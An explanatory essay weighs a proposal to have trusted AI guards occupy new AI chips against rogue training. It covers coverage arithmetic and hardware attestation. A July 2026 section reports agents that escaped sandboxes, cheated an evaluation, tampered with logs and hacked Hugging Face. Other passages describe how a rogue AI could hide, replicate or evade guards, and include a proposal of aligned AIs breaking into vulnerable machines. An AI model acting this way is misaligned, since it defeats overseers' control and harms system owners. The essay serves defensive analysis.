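# Should trusted AI systems occupy new computing hardware first, to block rogue training?

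## The proposal, its versions and its origins

Training a modern AI model takes specialised chips, usually thousands of them. One idea in AI safety is therefore to give AI systems that people believe to be safe standing control of new chips as they come into service, so that no rogue AI or rogue group could train a model on them. Nobody appears to have published a full blueprint. Parts of the idea appear in forum arguments from 2022, a 2025 concept from the research organisation RAND for software that competes with a rogue AI for machines, and engineering work on guards built into chips. These sources describe several different plans, and a good argument for one often doesn't support the others.

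### The terms

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it is in data centres, in chips called accelerators, such as data-centre GPUs, that are built for the arithmetic AI models need. A model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by passing data through the model, measuring the error, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating, often for weeks or months across many connected accelerators. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Running a trained model does not change its weights, and each copy needs far less hardware than training does.

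A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of its developers and users. It could use chips to run more copies of itself or to train a stronger successor, and the proposal is mainly about the successor. Rogue training means training or retraining a model without authorisation. People can also do this without a rogue AI, as when a criminal group steals a model and retrains it to remove its refusals.

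The guard is the trusted AI system that would occupy new machines. Occupying a machine means holding its capacity, or the right to decide what runs on it, before anyone else can. Coverage is the share of all relevant hardware that somebody has occupied. Provisioning is everything an operator does to a new machine between delivery and its first paid work, such as installing its low-level software, testing it and adding it to the network. It is an attractive time to occupy a machine because the operator is already loading software, nobody's work is on the machine yet, and software that sits at the lowest layer from the start can control what loads above it later.

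"Trusted" can mean two things here. In ordinary speech, a trusted system has earned confidence. To security engineers, a trusted component is one whose failure breaks the security of everything that relies on it, whether or not it deserves that reliance. A guard would be trusted in the engineers' sense from the day it was installed. Whether it was trustworthy would depend on its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend, including when nobody is checking) and on how hard it was to fool or take over. Even a guard with impeccable goals would let the rogue in if it accepted a forged authorisation.

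In this proposal, "trusted AI" can mean at most a system that its deployer judges, based on testing, to be aligned and hard to subvert. That judgement can be wrong, and others may not share it. A model that an American company has tested to its own satisfaction will not necessarily be trusted in Beijing.

### Four plans that look alike

In a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 accelerators, 7,000 are busy on a given night. A rogue AI with a little money and a stolen administrator's password is looking for somewhere to train. To the data centre's operators, "occupy the hardware first" could mean at least four things.

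They could give the other 3,000 chips to trusted AI systems doing work that somebody will pay for. This needs only the owner's consent, which the owner gives by renting out machines in the usual way. AI companies already do something like it every day, for profit rather than defence. This leaves the rogue no cheap idle chips to rent and none to use unnoticed. It may also lose income, since trusted systems are already doing the jobs it could have done to earn the rent. But a customer who bids more can still get a machine, and an intruder with the stolen password can still stop one job and start another on any of the 10,000 accelerators. The intruder must now displace somebody's work, though, and a paying customer whose job has vanished will probably complain.

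Useful work comes in bursts, however, and the owner could fill the gaps with throwaway computation that serves only to keep the chips occupied. The owner must again consent, and this time consent costs money, because 3,000 chips are drawing power and producing nothing of value. The filler denies the rogue physical capacity, both arithmetic and memory. It might also expose a theft, if a chip that was secretly doing something else fell behind on its filler. But the filler has to stop when a real job arrives, and an attacker who can forge the stop signal gets the chip.

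A guard on each machine decides what runs there, rather than keeping the chips busy. It can use little of each chip's capacity, so all 3,000 spare chips can sit idle. When a job arrives, the guard checks who sent it and what it appears to do, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. The guard can therefore deny the rogue permission to use any chip, busy or idle. In principle this deals with the stolen password, which paid work and filler do not, provided that the guard can tell rogue training from honest training and that an administrator cannot simply remove it.

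Consent is much harder to get for a guard. The owner has to accept a standing veto over the use of its own property, quite possibly held by a system that another company or government controls. Chip makers might have to build in support for the guard. One country's consent would cover only the machines in that country, and a rogue could look for unguarded machines elsewhere, so the governments of most countries with large data centres would have to require the arrangement or at least tolerate it.

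The remaining plan does not require the owner's consent. Trusted AI systems would spread onto other people's badly secured machines and hold them, so that a rogue AI arriving later could not get in. RAND's "digital vermin" concept is related. A government might authorise this on its own territory, but elsewhere it is intrusion, and entering a computer without authorisation is a crime in most countries. The plan would deny a rogue AI easy access to machines with unpatched flaws, but it would not affect the 10,000 accelerators unless their operator had been careless about security.

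The phrase "new hardware first" fits the guard best, since only the guard gains much from arriving during provisioning. Paid work and filler can start at any time, but they could still support a guard. If filler used the capacity the guard had not assigned, a job that got past the guard would have less room to run.

### From the AI Nanny to "free energy"

The oldest text behind the proposal, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), covers much more than chips. In it, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny", an artificial general intelligence (AGI), or system with broad human-like abilities. It would be smarter than people but not overwhelmingly so, with a gap roughly like that between humans and apes. The Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. It would hold off the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence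 moves beyond human control or understanding, while humanity worked out what sort of Singularity it wanted.

Goertzel gave the Nanny a list of built-in goals. It would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to do its job, which is the goal it shares with a guard on AI chips. It would also hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure that Goertzel admitted was arbitrary.

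His case rested on five premises. Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology. Advancing technology lets small groups do more damage with less money and skill. Human institutions will become less and less able to detect and stop this. A Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. A permanent or very long freeze on new technology is undesirable, so the Nanny must be temporary.

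The fourth premise drew the most direct criticism. According to *Nanny AI*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a "Friendly" AI, meaning one that stays reliably good for humanity. If they are right, a Nanny would provide little or no extra time to solve those problems, because most or all of them would have to be solved before it could be built safely.

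Goertzel had partly conceded this objection. He thought turning an AGI into a Nanny would be manageable if the system had explicit goals, but a more serious problem if its designers only weakly understood its internal workings, as with a close copy of the human brain. Today's leading models seem closer to the second case, because developers train them rather than writing out their goals, and only partly understand how they work inside. The objection should apply less strongly to a guard on a chip, which has a far smaller job than the Nanny and doesn't have to command robots or abolish diseases. How much less strongly depends on how clever an opponent's deception the guard has to detect.

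Goertzel conceded that a Nanny would "sort of" need a world government. Either a single party would install it without asking everybody else's permission, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they do today. He found both routes conceivable. Any plan to put a guard on every new accelerator faces the same choice. The Nanny's time limit was also less firm than the essay made it look. The abstract of Goertzel's journal paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) allows for a Nanny that delays the Singularity or one that prevents it permanently.

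In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, made chips central to the argument. He argued that because GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, about five more groups will be able to build an AI that could destroy the world within two years of the first group being able to. A careful leading group would therefore gain very little by refraining. In his view, it would have to use its own AI for a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to stop everybody else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example was "burn all GPUs", which he did not recommend but offered as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would need. He concluded that no AI weak enough to be safe through weakness alone could carry out an act on that scale.

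Occupying new chips can be read as an attempt at a counterexample. The GPUs would remain available for legitimate work, with a trusted AI system on them to guard against rogue training. New accelerators come from a few manufacturers and pass through known intermediaries before they are dispersed, so nobody would have to hunt down hardware across the world, a difficulty Yudkowsky himself thought unnecessary. Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning every GPU on Earth, but an operator could test a guard in one data centre and fix it if it failed.

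But his dilemma is harder to resolve than that. A guard simple enough for people to verify may be too simple to detect training that a cleverer system has disguised. Detecting it would take a powerful AI, which somebody would have to align first. Existing chips also have no guard on them.

The idea of taking resources before a hostile AI can get them comes from *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano called the notion of a pivotal act misguided. He thought that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger by many ordinary means, including advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used "to grow explosively". "Free energy" is a metaphor for unclaimed resources, such as untapped profits, work nobody is doing, and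 unsecured computers.

A comment under the post, evidently by Christiano since it explains his phrase in the first person, lists what he meant. Aligned systems would take the jobs that unaligned ones could have done, improve the equipment of armies and police so that a misaligned AI had no great advantage there, and make computers very hard to hack, preferably through better defences. In the worst case the comment describes, an aligned AI quickly breaks into any vulnerable machine. Another commenter liked the general aim but doubted that it would hold against an intelligent adversary, who would attack the weakest point.

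Christiano's list recognisably includes two of the four plans. Taking the jobs corresponds to keeping chips busy with paid work, and breaking into vulnerable machines first, which he entertained only as a fallback, corresponds to spreading without consent. The list doesn't mention filler or a guard on new accelerators. Its closest item is a hope that AI systems would help people negotiate and enforce agreements limiting access to destructive technologies, including powerful AI.

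The post also contains an objection that applies directly to the guard. Christiano wrote that many of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts have an AI lab gain overwhelming hard power and then use it for something fairly limited, such as restricting the availability of powerful computers. But the same power would let the lab dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary political influence was a likelier way to get such a restriction, though even that would be an unusual success by historical standards. His objection might not apply to a guard that governments had agreed on, but it would apply to one that a single lab installed on the world's new chips without asking, however benign its rules. Such a guard would resemble the pivotal acts Christiano was rejecting much more than his alternative of consuming the free energy.

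## How much hardware would have to be denied to a rogue trainer

Guarding new accelerators stops a rogue from training only if too few unguarded chips remain for the training run. A modest run needs at least a few thousand chips, and the world has tens of millions. Almost all of them would therefore have to be guarded, unless something else keeps the rogue away from most of the unguarded chips.

### From a training run to a number of chips

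Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers estimate that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (weight) for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2 of these, one multiplication and one addition, and working back from the error to find how to adjust the parameter takes about 4. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^25 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, so that figure is a reasonable place to start.

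The number of chips follows from how much work each chip can do in the time available:

n = F / (p × u × T)

Here F is the size of the run in FLOP, p is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, u is its utilisation (the fraction of that speed it achieves), and T is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, does about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs about 3,200 such chips, and one of 10^27 FLOP needs about 320,000.

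Such a chip is close to an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, doing arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a rogue that trained at 8 bits could use about half as many chips. Training for longer also reduces the number needed, and the smaller run needs only about 800 chips if it can last a year.

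Let K be the total stock of chips and c the coverage. The guard leaves (1 − c) × K chips uncovered, and the run is impossible when that number is smaller than n. Rearranged, occupation blocks the run only if

c > 1 − n/K

The 10^25 run needs 0.016% of a stock of 20 million chips, and the 10^27 run needs 1.6%. Trusted systems would have to occupy more than 99.984% of the stock to block the first run and more than 98.4% to block the second.

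### The stock, and what growth does to it

Twenty million is close to the real figure for the end of 2025. The research institute Epoch AI counts the world's accelerators in H100-equivalents, weighting each chip type by its rated speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The count is approximate because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five large chip designers, doesn't subtract retired chips, and mostly has uncertainty ranges that span a factor of about two.

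According to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 52 million by the end of 2026. Estimating from sales gives nearly the same total. The stock tripled in 2025, so buyers added about 13 million that year, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5 times a year. Buyers would therefore add another 33 million in 2026, for a total of about 53 million.

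The table uses both the earlier stock and the larger one. Its middle row covers xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP).

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Coverage needed, 20 million chips | Coverage needed, 52 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 99.984% | 99.994% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 98.4% | 99.4% |

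A guard that covered a constant share of the world's chips would therefore protect less each year. Covering 99% would have left 200,000 chips uncovered at the end of 2025, too few for the 10^27 run. At the end of 2026 it would leave 520,000, more than enough. If the stock grows 2.6 times again in 2027, to about 135 million, it would leave 1.35 million, enough for four such runs at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier projection, put the stock at 100 million at the end of 2027, which would still leave a million uncovered.

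Growth is less of a problem if the goal is to keep a rogue away from the frontier, meaning the largest training runs at leading labs. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in frontier language-model training has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, faster than the stock is growing now. A frontier run therefore takes a rising share of the world's chips, and the coverage needed to deny one falls. But some dangers probably don't depend on matching the frontier. If a model could help to build a biological weapon, it could still do so after leading labs had trained more capable ones. For such dangers, F stays fixed, or falls as training methods improve, while K keeps rising.

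The worst problem for a plan that starts with new hardware is the old hardware. Suppose every accelerator sold from January 2027 came with a guard that worked perfectly. The guards would cover about 61% of the stock by the end of 2027 and, if growth held, about 85% by the end of 2028. But the 52 million older chips would still be there, apart from those that had worn out, and they could support about 160 runs of 10^27 FLOP at the same time, or 16,000 of 10^25.

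The unguarded chips would also stay useful for years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, and a rogue trainer with few alternatives could keep using the chips after that. Guarding new chips keeps the unguarded pool from growing. To shrink it below the threshold, somebody would also have to install guards on old machines, buy them up, or wait many years for them to fail.

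### Who would have to agree

Concentrated ownership makes denial easier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An agreement among these five companies would therefore cover most of it. The remaining 29% is about 5.8 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, which is enough for 18 simultaneous training runs of 10^27 FLOP.

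A country acting by itself can't deny hardware to a rogue trainer either. Epoch AI estimates from import records and production data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An American law that covered every chip in the country would miss more than a quarter of that compute.

The supply chain is narrowest at manufacturing, where one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips and three companies make most of the fast memory they need. But Epoch AI notes that Huawei builds its accelerators through a separate supply chain, and they accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. A scheme that covered everything TSMC made would still miss them, and under the formula, gaps must stay well under 1%.

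American export controls on chips show how much a real system of control can leak. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world total sold by then. That many chips could support two training runs of 10^27 FLOP or about 200 of 10^25. The comparison isn't exact, because the smuggled chips went to many different buyers and a guard inside a chip would travel with it. Still, the United States was trying to keep track of these chips, and the leak was many times larger than a guard could allow.

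### One rogue, all the uncovered chips

A large simplification in the formula is that a single rogue can use every chip the guard doesn't cover. In reality, those chips are spread across many buildings and countries, they belong to people who want to use them, and most are already in use.

To allow for this, let f be the fraction of the uncovered chips that one rogue could bring together for a run. The condition becomes

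c > 1 − n/(f × K)

The result is very sensitive to f. With 52 million chips and f at 1%, the guard needs 99.4% coverage to block a 10^25 run but only 38% to block a 10^27 run. If f is 0.1%, blocking the 10^25 run takes about 94% coverage, and a rogue trainer could not complete the 10^27 run even without a guard.

Nobody knows what f is. One per cent of today's stock would be 520,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI lists as the world's largest AI data centre by compute. That seems a lot for a newcomer trying to avoid detection. A tenth of a per cent, or 52,000 H100-equivalents, seems more plausible.

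The 38% figure isn't reliable, though, because f will change as coverage rises. A rogue that can't use guarded chips will concentrate on unguarded ones, and the last of those will probably belong to the owners who ask the fewest questions. The adjusted formula does support the more modest claim that partial coverage could help against the largest rogue training runs, because ordinary obstacles already protect fairly well against them. Partial coverage does little against a run of 10^25 FLOP under either assumption.

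### What moves the threshold

All of this assumes that the rogue trains a model from scratch, which it may have no reason to do. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anybody to download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best of these models 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber ability. A rogue could fine-tune one of them, which means continuing its training on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose.

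By the same rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. At the speed assumed above, a single server with eight chips could do that arithmetic in about two days, although the model might need the memory of several servers. Denying a rogue trainer eight chips out of 52 million would require coverage above 99.99998%, which no plausible system of occupation achieves.

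How much this weakens the proposal depends on how much fine-tuning can change a model. Removing a model's refusals takes little compute, whereas turning a mediocre model into a brilliant one presumably takes a lot. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Leading labs spend heavily on some of those techniques, so a rogue couldn't necessarily afford them. Still, they make the size of the initial run a less reliable measure of what a rogue must do to get a dangerous model.

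Running copies of an existing model takes even less hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of about thirteen H100s. A rogue AI that wanted only to survive could split itself into many small groups of copies in different places, and nobody could find them all by watching for large concentrations of chips. It would be hard to eliminate, but it would be far poorer than any leading lab, and running more copies would leave more traces. The copies could contribute to training indirectly, by earning money to rent chips or researching how to train more cheaply. Occupying hardware first can't realistically prevent a rogue from replicating on this scale, but at best it could limit what the copies did next.

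Better training methods also lower the threshold. If, for illustration, they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year while the world's stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.6, the share of the stock needed for that ability would shrink almost eightfold a year. A run that takes 0.6% of the stock today would take about 0.01% in two years. These figures already account for faster chips, because the stock is measured in H100-equivalents.

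The remaining change is that the chips can be farther apart. In ordinary training, the chips exchange their adjustments to the model after every step, so they need very fast connections and generally sit in the same data centre. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, lets each group of chips take hundreds of steps on its own before the groups combine their results, so ordinary internet connections are fast enough. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, using machines across three continents. By the rule of 6, that run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of 10^25 FLOP.

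In 2025 the same company used reinforcement learning on scattered machines to improve an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, producing INTELLECT-2. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. It suits scattered machines because most of the work is making the attempts, and the machines making them seldom need to exchange data.

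Neither run was rogue, and both were small by the standards of the leading labs. They matter to the arithmetic because they raise f. A thousand uncovered sites with a few servers each are nearly harmless if training needs one building full of chips, but if training can run across all of them, they add up to one large, inefficient site. Its operator would have to keep a thousand owners from noticing.

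### Where a rogue could get its chips

Renting is the most ordinary way to get chips. The 10^25 run takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $21 million at an illustrative $3 an hour. A criminal group could have that much, as could an AI that had succeeded at fraud. The 10^27 run would cost about $2.1 billion. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's entire spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a provider could hardly overlook a new customer spending $2.1 billion, but one spending $21 million wouldn't stand out. Chips have also become harder to rent, with hourly prices up about 30% in 2026 by Epoch AI's account. Filling the world's chips with paid work should have roughly this effect, though nobody planned it as a defence.

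Buying chips costs more upfront and leaves more evidence. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the chips for the smaller run would cost about $110 million, excluding servers and a building. They would draw about 4.5 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads. The larger run would need nearly $11 billion of chips and about 450 megawatts. Satellite images can reveal a site that size, and Epoch AI uses them, along with building permits, to track 99 of the world's largest AI data centres. A 4.5-megawatt site, however, could pass for a normal industrial customer.

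The forum post *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues more generally that a rogue AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that each task interferes with the others. For example, a large training run makes the AI easier to detect. A commenter objected that secret training isn't difficult, because several small labs train models without the public learning any details. A defender of the post replied that the companies supplying those labs' data centres presumably know who their customers are. Both seem right, because they are talking about different observers. A rogue AI can easily hide a run's contents from the public, but it can't hide the existence of a large run from whoever supplies the power and machines, so it needs that supplier to be deceived, indifferent or complicit.

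A rogue trainer who breaks into someone else's machines doesn't have to pay for them, but must hold thousands of well-connected chips for weeks while the legitimate users notice that their computing jobs aren't running. A very large site could shorten that time. On the assumptions used here, all of Colossus 2 could do 10^25 FLOP in under five hours and 10^27 in about 20 days. Real training would be slower, because runs don't divide perfectly across so many chips, and taking over the entire site would be extremely conspicuous. Even so, defenders can't count on having 90 days to notice.

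The last source of hardware is a lab where the rogue trainer already works. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates, for December 2025, of 1.74 million H100-equivalents in use at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, about 1 million at Meta's frontier lab and 615,000 at SpaceXAI. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would take less than 0.2% of OpenAI's compute. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, so an unauthorised run of this size would have been one among many. A run of 10^27 FLOP over the same period would take 18% of the lab's compute, and people would surely ask what it was for.

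An AI agent inside a lab may have legitimate access to the cluster, the training code and the weights of the best models, so it wouldn't need to rent, buy or break into anything at first. In early 2026 the evaluation organisation METR assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to PulseAugur's summary, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not ones that could withstand serious security measures.

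### What happened in July 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI provide some evidence about agents taking control of computers. In the first, OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate each agent from the others and from outside systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

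In Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the evaluation within four hours. They then spent days working out how to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which 700 of them joined.

The investigators' text, reprinted in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, mentions the second incident, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that OpenAI described at the Black Hat security conference. The investigators focused mostly on July 7 to 13, so their work offers little independent evidence about the later compromise.

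These events make several parts of the rogue-training story more believable. Agents got out of environments meant to contain them, and hundreds of them worked together for days without permission. They reached another company's systems, and their own developer's infrastructure was compromised afterwards. Hacking is therefore a real route to somebody else's computers, and a position inside a lab looks like another. The agents were pursuing a test score, with no apparent ambition to take over the world, so a defence that waits for signs of a grand plan could easily miss the next case.

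The incidents are much weaker evidence about training. The agents were trying to get at the scorer, and cheating on a test doesn't show whether an agent would want to train a successor. Training one would also take far more than breaking into a company's systems. A rogue would have to hold 3,200 accelerators for 90 days, feed them data, recover from the hardware failures that interrupt long runs, and end up with a better model. The incidents support a fairly high estimate of how easily agents can get onto machines, but they leave f, the fraction of chips a rogue could assemble for a run, almost as uncertain as before.

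They also affect what should count as coverage. OpenAI was deliberately running these agents on computing power it supplied, so those chips would have counted as occupied under the plan to keep chips busy with trusted AI systems. If the occupant is the one that goes rogue, its chips should count as uncovered in the formula, and a leading lab has more than enough of them for a 10^25 run. A guard would have to be separate from the agents it was guarding against, and able to refuse a job even when the request came from inside the lab.

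## How hardware proves what it is running, and how the proof has been broken

A guard that can refuse a lab's own agents has to run somewhere the agents can't reach, and people outside the lab need a way to check that it is still running. Computer makers have worked on both problems for more than twenty years, mostly to keep intruders and dishonest administrators away from other people's data. Their methods work fairly well against an attacker who has only software, but poorly against the machine's owner.

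### From the factory to the first job

A new server's identity starts with a secret number unique to its processor. The chip maker stores the number during manufacture by burning some of the processor's microscopic fuses and leaving others intact. In AMD's server processors, a small separate processor on the same piece of silicon, called the Secure Processor, derives a signing key from this number (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). By design, no other part of the machine can read the number. AMD holds a master key and uses it, through an intermediate key, to certify every chip's signing key. Anyone with AMD's public certificates can then check whether a signature came from a genuine AMD chip.

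When the operator switches the server on, the Secure Processor starts before the main processor. Its first instructions come from the boot ROM, code built into the chip that not even AMD can change afterwards. The boot ROM is the root of trust, meaning that every later check assumes it is correct. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), the boot ROM code then fetches the next program from a memory chip on the motherboard, checks AMD's signature on it and runs it. That program sets up the hardware and loads more firmware, the low-level software that operates a device.

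Under secure boot, a machine runs only code that has a valid signature, so whoever holds the signing key decides what can run. AMD holds the key for the Secure Processor's firmware. The server's manufacturer can lock the processor to the manufacturer's own key for the firmware that starts the operating system, but Shen and Qin report that most motherboard makers never set this up. Servers usually arrive with Microsoft's keys for checking the operating system, and an owner can normally replace them or turn the check off. An accelerator's designer signs its main firmware, so the owner of an Nvidia GPU can't install a guard there without Nvidia's help.

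Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection. Operators use it to restart machines and install firmware remotely, even when the main processor is off. Anyone who steals the operator's password for it gains much of the operator's power. Shen and Qin used one to rewrite the firmware of their test machine. The controller could also serve as a guard. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", suggest replacing the management controller on existing accelerators with a version that checks how the accelerator is used.

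Secure boot stops bad code, whereas measured boot only records what loaded. It relies on a hash function H, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint that nobody can practically forge. The record grows by one step for each piece of software:

m_k = H(m_(k−1), d_k)

Here m_k is the record after k pieces have loaded, and d_k describes the latest piece. For a virtual machine on an AMD server, each piece is a page of memory, and d_k covers its contents, address and permissions. Because each step includes the previous record, changing a single byte or loading two pages in a different order changes the final value. Malicious software can still load, but it can't remove itself from the record afterwards.

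Remote attestation sends that record to a remote verifier. The verifier supplies a fresh random number, which the Secure Processor includes in a signed report to show that the report is new. The report is about a kilobyte long and also contains the final fingerprint and the firmware versions. The verifier checks the signature against AMD's certificates, checks that AMD hasn't revoked the chip's certificate, and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. To know what fingerprint to expect, the verifier needs an exact copy of the approved software. Other people can confirm that the copy matches the published source code only if they can rebuild it byte for byte, and even a timestamp left in one file would prevent a match.

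AMD also ties the signing key to the firmware version, so that a machine with old, vulnerable firmware can't pass as an updated one. In simplified form, firmware with version number v receives the seed

s_v = H^(255−v)(s)

which is the fused secret s after 255 − v rounds of hashing. Version 10 gets a seed hashed 245 times and version 11 gets one hashed 244 times. Version 11 can work out version 10's seed by hashing once more, but nobody can run a hash backwards to go from 10 to 11. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore learns nothing about the keys for newer versions. An attacker who gets s itself has the keys for all of them.

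The hypervisor is the last software to load before the server runs any workloads. It divides the server into virtual machines and allocates memory, processor time and devices to each one. The cloud company or lab that operates the server controls the hypervisor.

### Why the lowest layer wins

A program can learn about its machine only through the layers beneath it. If the guard is an ordinary program, it gets its list of everything else running on the server from the operating system, and an administrator who has altered the operating system can leave a training run off that list. If the guard is part of the operating system, a hypervisor can give it false information about the hardware. If the guard is in the hypervisor, whoever controls the firmware can start a different hypervisor.

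This is the main reason for focusing on new hardware. On a machine in service for a year, somebody else may already have changed the layers the guard relies on. The factory can also set layers that can't be changed during provisioning, since nobody can fuse a new secret or a different boot ROM into a finished chip.

The drawback of new protective hardware is that it takes years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it might take 1 to 4 years to get it into all the leading accelerator designs, and 3.7 to 7.9 years in total, counted from the day the manufacturer starts work, to displace the older chips in frontier development. Firmware and software are much faster to change, but they have to rely on whatever security the chips already have.

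Confidential computing tries to make an exception to the rule about layers by using the processor to protect a program from the hypervisor beneath it. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and detects attempts to substitute or replay the memory's contents. Asad and colleagues write that the customer exchanges trust in many parties "for concentrated trust in one", the chip maker.

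A guard could run inside a protected virtual machine like this, but the hypervisor could still refuse to run the machine or stop it at any time. AMD doesn't try to prevent this, because whoever controls the power switch can always cut off service. A bank would notice that its protected machine had stopped and move its work elsewhere, but stopping the guard would leave the owner with a server full of unguarded accelerators. A distant authority might notice that the attestation reports had stopped, but the chips would keep working unless their own firmware required the guard's approval.

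Confidential computing can also hide a rogue's work. If the guard is in the hypervisor and a customer trains a model inside a protected virtual machine, the guard can't read that machine's memory, because the encryption that keeps a dishonest administrator out of a hospital's records also keeps out the guard. The guard can still see how much hardware the customer is using and for how long, and it can turn the customer away.

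### Resident controllers and enclaves already in service

Several of these mechanisms are already widely used. The oldest is the trusted platform module, a small chip or piece of firmware that keeps the measured-boot record and signs it on request. Microsoft requires one for Windows 11. The module cannot control what the computer runs, so it is a precedent for the guard's reports but not for its vetoes.

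Intel's Management Engine is a closer precedent for a standing occupant. It is a separate processor that Intel has built into nearly all its platforms since about 2008. It runs firmware that only Intel can sign, has access to the machine's hardware beneath the operating system, and can stay on while the computer appears to be off. Some owners have tried to remove it, and in 2016 volunteers released a tool that deletes most of its firmware. But a computer with none of that firmware typically fails to start or shuts down after about half an hour. In 2017 researchers at the security company Positive Technologies found a hidden setting that disables most of the engine after start-up. Intel said it added the setting for computer makers whose customers were evaluating an American government security programme.

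Intel's Management Engine shows that a manufacturer can put a controller beneath the operating system of hundreds of millions of computers without asking each owner, and can make it very hard to remove by designing the machine to depend on it. The engine doesn't check whether the owner's computations are permitted, though, and owners would have a much stronger motive to remove one that did. In 2017 Intel also had to patch serious vulnerabilities that could let an attacker run code inside the engine, beneath any security software on the main processor.

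Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single application by running it in an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system can't read. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, as AMD's SEV-SNP does. *Конец эпохи SGX* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Intel has stopped developing SGX but promises security updates until the early 2030s.

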